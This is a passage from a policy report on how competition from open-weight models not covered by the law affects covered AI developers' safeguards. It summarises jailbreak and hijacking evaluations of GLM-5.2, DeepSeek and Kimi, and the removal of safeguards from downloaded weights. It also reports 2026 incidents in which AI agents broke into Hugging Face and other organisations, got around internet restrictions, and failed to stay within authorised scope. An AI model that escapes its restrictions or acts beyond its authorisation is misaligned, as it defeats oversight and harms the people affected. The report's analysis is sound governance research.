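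*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) later tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on DeepSeek's own hosted service. The model refused every direct harmful request, but its safeguards failed almost every time under attack. CAISI's use of downloaded weights therefore probably doesn't explain most of DeepSeek's weakness.

### Mixed results for newer models

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's 2025 models did. CAISI put it in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and gave the attacker four possible goals. CAISI used separate practice scenarios to pick the strongest of 31 publicly known attacks for each combination of goal and entry point. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

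Public attacks are a fairly easy test, because a developer can train its model against them. NIST had already warned that tests need to adapt as models learn to resist known attacks, so CAISI also used an automated system that kept inventing new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones. The adaptive test covered only one goal and one entry point, so it's limited evidence about hijacking in general.

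GLM-5.2's safeguards against helping hackers depended on how openly malicious the request was. CAISI asked it 30 questions with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, then repeated them using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, even though each could run to 300 turns.

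Those ten tasks had no stated harmful purpose, and a security team might legitimately ask for the same work. A developer that hosts its model can give verified security staff more access than other users, as Anthropic does. Z.ai can't check who is using a copy of GLM-5.2 on someone else's computer, so it would have to make the model either refuse or fulfill such requests for all users.

GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but it answered many more than the American models did, and in more detail.

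Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had similar gaps in its safeguards against hacking. UK AISI and CAISI found in July that they didn't stop the model from attempting to develop exploits or attack simulated networks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in late October that Kimi was curbing offensive hacking, so Moonshot may have tightened the safeguards since. If so, the change applies to Moonshot's service and later versions of the model, but not to copies of the July weights that people already have.

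CAISI tested the American models with all their safeguards on, including the classifiers that ordinary customers face, while the open-weight models had only the safeguards built into them. It chose this setup because it matches how people would run each model. CAISI adds that results from the Chinese companies' own services might differ, especially for safeguards. However, it tested the open-weight models with their refusals intact, and calls the results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them.

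Test results from different studies are also hard to combine. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) notes that many evaluations cover only one kind of attack or a few kinds of risk. Success rates also leave out effort, so a safeguard that fails after ten minutes and one that fails after a month of expert work can both have a failure rate of 100%. In July, FAR.AI, the research organisation where Struppek and colleagues work, started ranking models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the first four models it tested this way. Cost is more useful than success rates for competitor clauses, because it indicates how many blocked users could realistically switch.

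### Why safeguards on open weights last less well

A hosted developer keeps control of its model after release. An open-weight developer gives up most of that control, as the table shows.

| Protection | Hosted service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals built into the model | Users can't change the model itself | Users can modify the model |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them | Whoever runs the model decides whether to use them |
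| Monitoring and account bans | The developer can see misuse and act on it | The developer sees nothing |
| Fixing a weakness | The fix reaches every user | Old copies keep the weakness |
| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Existing copies remain |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched back to the earlier version, but it couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

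Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of altered open-weight text models that lack the original safeguards. Even users with no bad intentions can weaken a model's safeguards by adapting it to their own work. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can make a model impossible to alter, and that developers can only hope to make harmful changes difficult enough to deter most people.

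Open weights also let people add safeguards. Ticong reports that Huawei worked with Zhejiang University on a version of DeepSeek's model called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. This could help a company that wants a safer chatbot, but someone planning an attack can still use the original.

China technology expert Samm Sacks argues in Semafor's *Chinese Open Weight Models Reignite AI Safety Debate* that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. That is a good answer to businesses worried about sending their data to China, but it is less reassuring about misuse, since the server's owner may be the attacker.

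Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the most promising durable protection. Casper and colleagues report that removing a whole scientific field from the data can make it harder to teach the model that field later. One such filter took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Removing examples of bad behaviour, or material on a very narrow topic, seems to work less well.

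Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because finding security flaws takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix them or exploit them. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two. Developers may also not find out that a filter failed until the end of a long training run. Filtering is the most durable protection now available, but it is therefore likely to help least with hacking, where the outside models' dangerous capabilities are best documented.

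Developers can also release a model in stages, starting with limited access and publishing the weights later. This lets them watch how people use it and fix problems before the release becomes irreversible. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September 2026. Once the weights are public, though, a staged release offers no more protection than any other release.

### What China's rules require

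Chinese developers that fall outside the Californian and European laws must still follow binding rules at home. China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launching a service that could influence public opinion, which in practice means any public chatbot. Providers must also prevent illegal content and act against users who break the law.

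Under a technical standard for these assessments, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it isn't meant to answer. The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the state, promotion of terrorism, discrimination and violations of privacy, but has no separate categories for biological weapons or loss of control. Some of the refusals, such as those about terrorism, would still reduce catastrophic risk, but a company could do well on the assessment mainly by making its chatbot politically cautious.

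China also has binding requirements for labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised Chinese companies for several practices that these rules require, though no Chinese company ranked in the top three.

The rules protect users outside China only partly. If DeepSeek builds refusals into a model to pass its assessment, anyone who downloads the model gets those refusals too, at least at first, but not the filters on DeepSeek's Chinese service. The interim measures might not apply to a company that only posted weights on a foreign website, because that might not count as offering a public service in mainland China.

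Chinese guidance on catastrophic risk goes further than the binding rules. The AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as well as loss of control over AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the framework matches specific risks with technical countermeasures and calls for an AI safety assessment system. Regulators, academics and companies all contributed to it, so it could become a basis for later policy.

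The government has paid more attention to these risks in 2026. Concordia AI reported in September that the committee had issued version 3.0 of the framework and that China's AI regulator had raised concerns about loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" to balance the benefits and security risks of open weights.

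So far China has let its developers keep releasing open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials didn't consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. China introduced new export controls on AI in October, but Concordia AI doesn't expect them to end open-weight releases.

### Which outside developers have safety frameworks?

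At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four more signed later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counted 12 that had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, were not among them.

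Stelling and colleagues scored each framework against 65 criteria, taken mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at only 34%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

Cohere, which is Canadian, also scored low, so weak frameworks aren't limited to Chinese developers. Its framework did score 25% for having an executive in charge of risk, the same as Microsoft's, while most of the twelve scored nothing on this measure. However, Cohere may be covered by the EU law. Its Command A model has 111 billion parameters, so it would reach the EU's threshold with about 15 trillion training tokens. It would need about 150 trillion to reach California's, far more than developers normally use.

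These scores measure companies' written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues caution may not reflect actual practice. A company might test its models carefully without a framework, or have a good framework and ignore it.

Z.ai seems to have done the most among the Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute noted in December 2025 that the company had begun to share more about how it assesses risks. The next edition of the institute's index, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), called Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with building some safety research into its products. Z.ai staff also helped write the open-weight risk framework by Tse and colleagues, a research paper that doesn't commit the company to anything.

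DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't sign the Seoul commitments and had no comparable frameworks at the time of the December 2025 index. It isn't clear that either has published one since. But both signed Chinese industry commitments in December 2024 that include testing models for safety before release. A year later, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that DeepSeek had run such tests on V3.2. DeepSeek may have tested the model without saying so, but a covered developer could judge the model's safeguards only by running its own tests.

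Chinese institutes have partly filled the gap. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" that give early warning of a danger and "red lines" that should stop development or deployment. It is open to any developer and, like the Seoul frameworks, voluntary.

In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, released test results for two models from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the academy rated the risk of one of these 15 models as controllable, three as low and nine as medium. The other two were presumably rated higher. The academy has anonymised most of its published results, so outsiders usually can't tell which company has a problem.

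*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes Concordia AI's monitoring platform, which names the models it tracks. The platform covers 15 leading developers worldwide, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, and looks at hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia has worked with Z.ai, so it isn't completely independent of the companies it monitors. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, as several models crossed a key threshold. Risk can rise even while safeguards improve, if capabilities grow faster.

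## Have outside developers led covered ones to relax safeguards?

Competition from outside developers has affected covered developers' prices and release plans, but there is much less evidence that it has weakened their safeguards. No covered developer seems to have publicly lowered a safeguard against catastrophic misuse because of an outside developer's model. The closest cases are OpenAI's decision to publish the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025 and Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. DeepSeek's success probably influenced OpenAI's decision. Anthropic cited competitors as a reason for its decision, but it seems to have meant mainly other covered developers.

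| Episode | Safeguards | Releases | Prices | Rivals involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI after DeepSeek-R1, early 2025 | Showed users more of its models' reasoning | Promised to bring some forward | Lower | DeepSeek (outside) |
| Anthropic after R1 | Stricter by May | No announced change | Unchanged | DeepSeek (outside) |
| Meta after R1 | No known change | Largest model postponed | Weights already free | DeepSeek (outside) |
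| OpenAI's gpt-oss, August 2025 | Gave up control over copies | New open-weight release | Free to download | Three Chinese developers (outside), as a comparison |
| Anthropic's new policy, February 2026 | Existing ones kept, future promises weakened | Promise to pause dropped | No announced change | Unnamed, probably mostly covered |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, summer and autumn 2026 | Stricter | Slower | No known link | None cited |

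### The reaction to DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several maths and coding tests, at a much lower price. Neither California's nor the EU's frontier duties applied yet, so DeepSeek gained no advantage from being outside them. The episode therefore only shows how American companies respond to a cheap rival with weak safeguards.

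A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that R1 was impressive for its price and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January. R1 can't have changed that date much, because Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would ship in about two weeks.

DeepSeek's effect on prices is more plausible. OpenAI charged $4.40 per million tokens of o3-mini's output, 63% less than for o1-mini but still about twice what DeepSeek charged for R1. It also gave o3-mini to free users, who hadn't had a reasoning model before. DeepSeek probably encouraged both decisions, though AI prices were already falling quickly.

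OpenAI did loosen one restriction because of R1. It had hidden most of its models' written reasoning, partly so that rivals couldn't train on it, while DeepSeek showed users everything R1 wrote. On Reddit on 31 January, Altman said OpenAI would show more and credited R1 for the change. OpenAI began doing so a week later, and added a step that removes unsafe content. This is the most direct example of an outside model leading a covered developer to loosen a restriction, but the restriction mainly protected OpenAI's business.

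Better evidence of rushed safety work in the same period concerns other rivals. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, 2025) reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers from months to days. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, and the article named Meta, Google and xAI as the companies OpenAI was racing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient.

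Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, played R1 down. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek's V3 model was close in performance to American models seven to ten months older. He then told the podcast ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model was about the worst Anthropic had tested at withholding information useful for biological weapons. Anthropic released its next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February at the same price as its predecessor. In May, a few months after R1's release, it strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse by turning on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4.

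Anthropic also narrowed a security rule that May, for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders or employees compromised by a foreign state. The earlier rule had exempted only the most sophisticated of the state-compromised employees. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. Companies sometimes relax rules for reasons unrelated to rivals, so a relaxation soon after a rival's release isn't enough to show a connection.

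Meta had the most direct reason to respond, because it published its models' weights and R1 competed for the same users. On an earnings call on 29 January, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was still studying DeepSeek's innovations and hoped to use some of them. Five days later, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, with the "net new" test. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it had promised to publish such a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, so R1 probably didn't prompt it. Meta released two Llama 4 models in April but postponed the largest, Behemoth.

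### OpenAI's return to open weights

R1's largest effect was probably on OpenAI's attitude to open weights. In the Reddit session, Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it wasn't the top priority. In March he announced plans for an open-weight model. He postponed it twice that summer, the second time for more safety tests, and OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August.

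The decision affected safeguards as well as releases, since OpenAI can't monitor or withdraw copies that other people run. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous a modified copy might be by making versions as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They compared these versions with o3, OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time, and in biology also with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

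| Test | Compared with the Chinese models | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: practical know-how that is rarely written down | Similar to Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Biology: finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than R1-0528 | Worse |
| Biology: long answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Biology: diagnosing failed experiments, using unpublished protocols | Clearly better | Worse |
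| Biology: four outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web browsing | Similar |
| Hacking: competition challenges | Not compared | Worse |
| Hacking: simulated networks | Not compared | Both failed every one without hints |

The modified model scored higher than human experts on the long answers about biological threats but lower than them on finding errors in protocols. The unmodified model scored zero on the long answers because it refused to give them. On most of the biology tests, the unmodified gpt-oss did no better, or only slightly better, than an open-weight model that was already available. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

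"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" says that the results "contributed to" OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. It also explains that the comparison with existing models was given more weight than in OpenAI's earlier releases, because the company can do so little once the weights are out. So the Chinese models did affect how OpenAI judged gpt-oss.

But OpenAI probably didn't need the comparison to justify the release under its Preparedness Framework. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both areas. A model below High doesn't trigger the safeguards that section 4.3 would allow OpenAI to lower. However, OpenAI might have been less willing to go ahead if no Chinese open-weight models had existed.

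The comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead in the biology scores, because Wallace and colleagues did not modify the Chinese models in the same way and so underestimated what someone could do with them. The hacking tests did not include the Chinese models, so they don't measure how much gpt-oss added to what hackers could already download.

Models with similar scores may also differ in how useful they are to an attacker. The researchers acknowledge that they treated scores as the only measure of added risk, although some models may be easier to run or adapt. The larger version of gpt-oss fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, while R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs a far more expensive machine. Someone who couldn't run R1 might be able to run gpt-oss, and it would help that person much more than the difference of a few points suggests.

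Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on marginal risk, because a series of small steps could eventually bring open-weight models to High or Critical capability. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss became one of those steps, since other developers can now compare their own models with it.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

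Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained in an interview with TIME why the company had eased its safety restrictions. Futurism quotes him as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

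In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons, and rivals were not the main point of any of them:

- Tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that it was high either.
- Governments had acted slowly and now cared more about economic growth and competitiveness.
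- One company might not be able to provide the protections that future models would need. RAND, for example, says its highest level of security is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Competition still matters to the last reason, because a company with close rivals could lose its position while it waited for adequate security.

Anthropic didn't say which competitors it meant. The announcement mentions OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but as companies that had followed Anthropic's example by adopting similar frameworks. City AM ran the headline *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. The policy's two promises to delay work depend on competitors that have a "highly capable" model or soon will, which in February 2026 were most likely other large American companies. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said that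 some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, but declined to name them.

Chinese developers may have been part of Anthropic's reasoning, since it accused three of them of copying Claude that same month. But they were several months behind, which doesn't fit Kaplan's description of rivals blazing ahead. The main pressure probably came from companies that have the same legal duties as Anthropic. If so, extending those laws to DeepSeek would not have removed that pressure.

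Anthropic also changed its promises in anticipation of what rivals might do, which is the weakest of the baselines for judging risk. It wrote in version 3.0 that the scenario it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers carried on, "has not yet arisen". It kept that sentence in version 3.4 in July, after the release of GLM-5.2 and several other strong open-weight models.

### What Anthropic actually weakened

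The best independent assessment is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard but had weakened its commitment to add stronger ones later. For example, Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry have security good enough to stop state-backed thieves, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

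The old promise always had an exception. The first version of the policy, in September 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, three months before R1 was released, also let Anthropic loosen them if a rival reached one of its thresholds without equivalent protections.

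Williams and Freund explain that before version 3.0, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Suppose the strong standard is 8 out of 10 and the weaker one is 5. If Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are, it would have stayed at 8 under the old rule but stays at 5 under the new one. Since companies usually know little about each other's safeguards, the change could matter even if no rival is careless.

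The two researchers were fairly negative about the policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think it is better for Anthropic to admit that it wouldn't pause than to leave in place a promise it would break. They also point out that the old exception gave Anthropic a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Anthropic now has to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals instead. The researchers' main worry about other companies is that they will copy the weaker promises but not the reports.

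Anthropic has since added some outside checks. In April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers and the right to regular briefings. Anthropic's legal duties also limit the change's practical effect. It signed the EU's code of practice, which allows it to go ahead with a model only if the model's risks are acceptable.

### Critics and Karnofsky's replies

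Many critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. On 1 April 2026, the blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old policy when deciding whether to support or work for the company. He thought the exception for careless rivals had seemed meant for emergencies, but that Anthropic now wouldn't hold back unless every relevant competitor agreed to do the same.

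Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He also pointed to an exchange in which Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had insisted that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger later replied that he had only described the policy's conditions and had not promised that they would never change. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted the company held accountable for breaking its word.

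Karnofsky agreed that the original policy had given too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment. But he denied that a voluntary pause had ever been its main purpose. He had hoped the policy would push companies to improve their safeguards and give governments practices to turn into law. He also rejected the idea that Anthropic would now go ahead whatever the risk. He said a pause might still be right in some circumstances, but he couldn't define them well enough in advance to promise one.

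Karnofsky's most important argument was about incentives. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within about two years. He saw no way to build the required protection against state-backed attackers in that time without slowing development about as much as a pause would. Staff therefore had a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could stop the company's work. He expected them to report risks more honestly if crossing a threshold no longer threatened that work.

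The argument is reasonable, but it applies to any rule with serious consequences. A factory that must close if it reports a leak also has a reason to hide it, and regulators usually respond by sending inspectors rather than letting the factory stay open. Anthropic could have kept the promise and asked outsiders to judge whether its models had crossed the thresholds. Karnofsky thought there were too few established organisations for Anthropic to commit to outside review that early, though the company had begun trying it.

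Another critic objected to dividing developers into careful and careless ones, arguing that carefulness depends on what a company does. A company that races to keep up with a careless rival stops being careful, and the world gains less from having it in the lead. Karnofsky would presumably answer that Anthropic can move fast and still do more safety work than its rivals. That depends on how much safety work it keeps doing when the work is expensive, which is what the old promise was meant to guarantee.

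### OpenAI has not announced using its clause

OpenAI does not seem to have publicly invoked section 4.3. Since the section requires a public acknowledgement, the lack of one is fairly good evidence that OpenAI hasn't formally used it. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with rivals' models, but they didn't ask to lower a required safeguard.

The hacking results for 2026 provide a harder test. In February, OpenAI treated a launch as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). By July, UK AISI had found that GLM-5.2, which anyone could download and modify to remove its refusals, did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on short hacking tasks. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that another developer had released a High model without comparable safeguards, and it had a commercial reason to do so, but it announced no decision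 to relax its own safeguards on that basis.

It may have seen little point, because it was already moving to stronger models with no open-weight equivalent. It could also have taken GLM-5.2 into account under section 4.2, which requires no announcement, so outsiders would probably never know.

### Pauses and stricter safeguards in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, both covered developers, stopped some of their work in the same months of 2026 that outside developers released new models. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai began its staged release of GLM-5.3 in September. This suggests that outside competition was not strong enough to force safeguards down, because such pressure should have made covered developers reluctant to slow their work.

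OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The second pause covered training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models with tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

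Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how OpenAI then cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is stronger evidence than a short training pause, since customers could have bought rival models instead.

Anthropic also slowed down. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

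Both companies also put stricter limits on their most capable hacking models. Anthropic gave only selected users access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI built the public version of GPT-6 Astra to refuse advanced hacking requests. These decisions are limited evidence of how the companies respond to outside competition, because no open-weight model could match either model at hacking. The companies therefore had little basis for claiming that their safeguards were pointless, and they may behave differently once someone publishes an open-weight model that can.

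The pauses have a similar limitation. Two weeks is about 6% to 12% of a lead of four to eight months, so OpenAI could stop for that long without an outside developer catching up. Other covered developers were much closer. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put GPT-6 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points on 7 September. Two weeks later, Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the best open-weight model. So OpenAI paused despite facing a greater competitive threat from Anthropic than from any outside developer.

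Serious incidents also changed the companies' incentives. By September OpenAI faced a Senate investigation over the Hugging Face attack, and another breach could have led to lawsuits or new laws. Pausing may have been the cheaper choice even for a company that cared only about profit. The pauses show that companies sometimes slow down despite competition, but they aren't evidence that either company would accept a long delay when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

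Anthropic evidently doesn't drop every restriction that its rivals have dropped. In the week it dropped its promise to pause, it still limited the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and some kinds of surveillance, while competitors had signed broader agreements with the Pentagon, according to City AM. thezvi criticized the new policy but credited the company for standing firm in the dispute over those limits.

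### Telling real reasons from convenient ones

A company that wants to relax a safeguard to save money or please customers has an obvious reason to blame a rival, because that makes the decision look forced. Its explanation is therefore only weak evidence of why it acted. Suppose rivals really cause 30% of decisions to relax safeguards. Companies cite rivals in 80% of those cases, and in 50% of the cases where the real reason is something else. When a company cites a rival, the chance that the rival was the real cause is then

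(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 41%

The numbers are invented, but they show that the explanation should change an observer's mind only a little, from 30% to 41%.

Anthropic probably didn't adopt its new policy because of any particular rival's release in early 2026. Karnofsky began pushing for the policy in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and he described it mainly as a correction of design flaws, not a response to a recent change among competitors. OpenAI added section 4.3 in April 2025, less than three months after R1, which makes a reaction to R1 seem more plausible. But Anthropic already had a similar clause, so OpenAI may have adopted an idea that was spreading through the industry.

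It also helps if a company names the rival's model and publishes a comparison. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in biology, so outsiders can criticise the tests it chose. Anthropic published no comparison with competitors when it dropped its promise to pause, so nobody can check whether rivals were as careless as it assumed. Its rules on marginal risk would require more detail if it cited rivals in a risk report to justify going ahead with a model.

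Companies can also relax a safeguard because of a rival without saying so, intentionally or not. A developer can make a misuse classifier a little less strict, and users will notice only that the model refuses fewer requests. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish material changes to their frameworks, but a small change to a classifier may not change the framework. The lack of public cases is therefore much better evidence against large, openly justified reductions than against small, unannounced ones.

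## Does regulating some developers shift AI work or pressure elsewhere?

A law that binds only some developers can lose part of its benefit even if they all obey it. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a company's location, size, structure or releases so that the stricter rule doesn't apply. For example, a developer might stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to avoid being covered by SB 53. Leakage means that harmful activity shifts from developers the rule covers to developers it doesn't. This happens when a hacker turns to GLM-5.2 after Claude refuses to help, even though nobody has rearranged anything to avoid a law.

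The usual measure is the leakage rate:

leakage rate = growth of the harmful activity outside the rule ÷ its reduction inside

In the earlier invented example of 100 people trying to misuse a model, suppose a law makes a covered developer block 95% of attempts instead of 60%. Successes on its own model fall from 40 to 5, while those on the rival's model rise from 24 to 38. The leakage rate is the 14 added successes divided by the 35 prevented, or 40%. Under this example's simple assumptions, the rate always equals s × q, where s is the share of blocked users who switch and q is how useful the rival's model is to them.

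The leakage rate can be higher if the law also strengthens the rival. Suppose ordinary customers switch to the rival too, and it spends their money on a better model, which raises q from 0.5 to 0.6. About 46 people then succeed on the rival's model, and the leakage rate is 62%. If q rose above about 0.78, the rate would exceed 100% and the law would do more harm than good.

### What happened with carbon

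Nobody seems to have measured a leakage rate for AI safety law, but economists have studied leakage from climate policy for decades. When one region charges factories for their carbon emissions, production may move to regions that don't. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies of schemes that require companies to hold tradable permits for their emissions. Across 25 modelling studies, estimated leakage rates ranged from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of about 27%. A negative rate means that emissions outside the scheme also fell, for example because cleaner technology spread.

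The models predicted less leakage from schemes that covered more of the world's emissions. Each extra 10 percentage points of coverage lowered the estimated leakage rate by nearly 5 points. The review cites an estimate by Paroussos and colleagues that leakage through industrial competition would drop from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts.

Researchers who studied companies' behavior after the schemes began found less leakage through trade than the models had predicted. The average effect on international trade was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is partly because the EU gave its most vulnerable industries free permits in the early years, so the rule hardly affected them. Eskander and Fankhauser (2021) found no evidence that climate laws more broadly had increased international leakage over two decades. In rich countries, the long-run leakage rate may even have been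 negative.

However, Chen and colleagues found a significant shift of investment away from regulated regions in both Europe and China, and the shift was larger in industries that need little fixed capital. China's trial schemes had this effect within about four years, at an average price of only $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide. So even an inexpensive rule can move investment, perhaps because companies expect it to become stricter. Studies in the review also found that size thresholds push resources toward smaller, unregulated and more polluting firms in the same industry.

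### Why AI might leak more than steel, or less

Model weights cost almost nothing to copy, whereas steel is heavy and a steelworks takes years to build. A company in Berlin can often switch to a model from Hangzhou by changing a few lines of code. An outside developer therefore doesn't need new factories to serve customers who leave a covered developer. A single open-weight release can serve everyone who has or can rent the hardware to run it.

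Training new models is much harder to move. It takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which Chinese developers struggle to buy, and engineers who mostly live in a few cities. It also takes money, much of it from customers in the United States and Europe. Leakage through training should therefore be slow, although leakage through the use of existing models could be fast.

The chip shortage depends on American export policy, which has been unsteady. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. If each of Alibaba's chips performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they could complete a run of 10^26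 operations in about 39 days, which would in theory put Alibaba over California's threshold.

### What SB 53 costs

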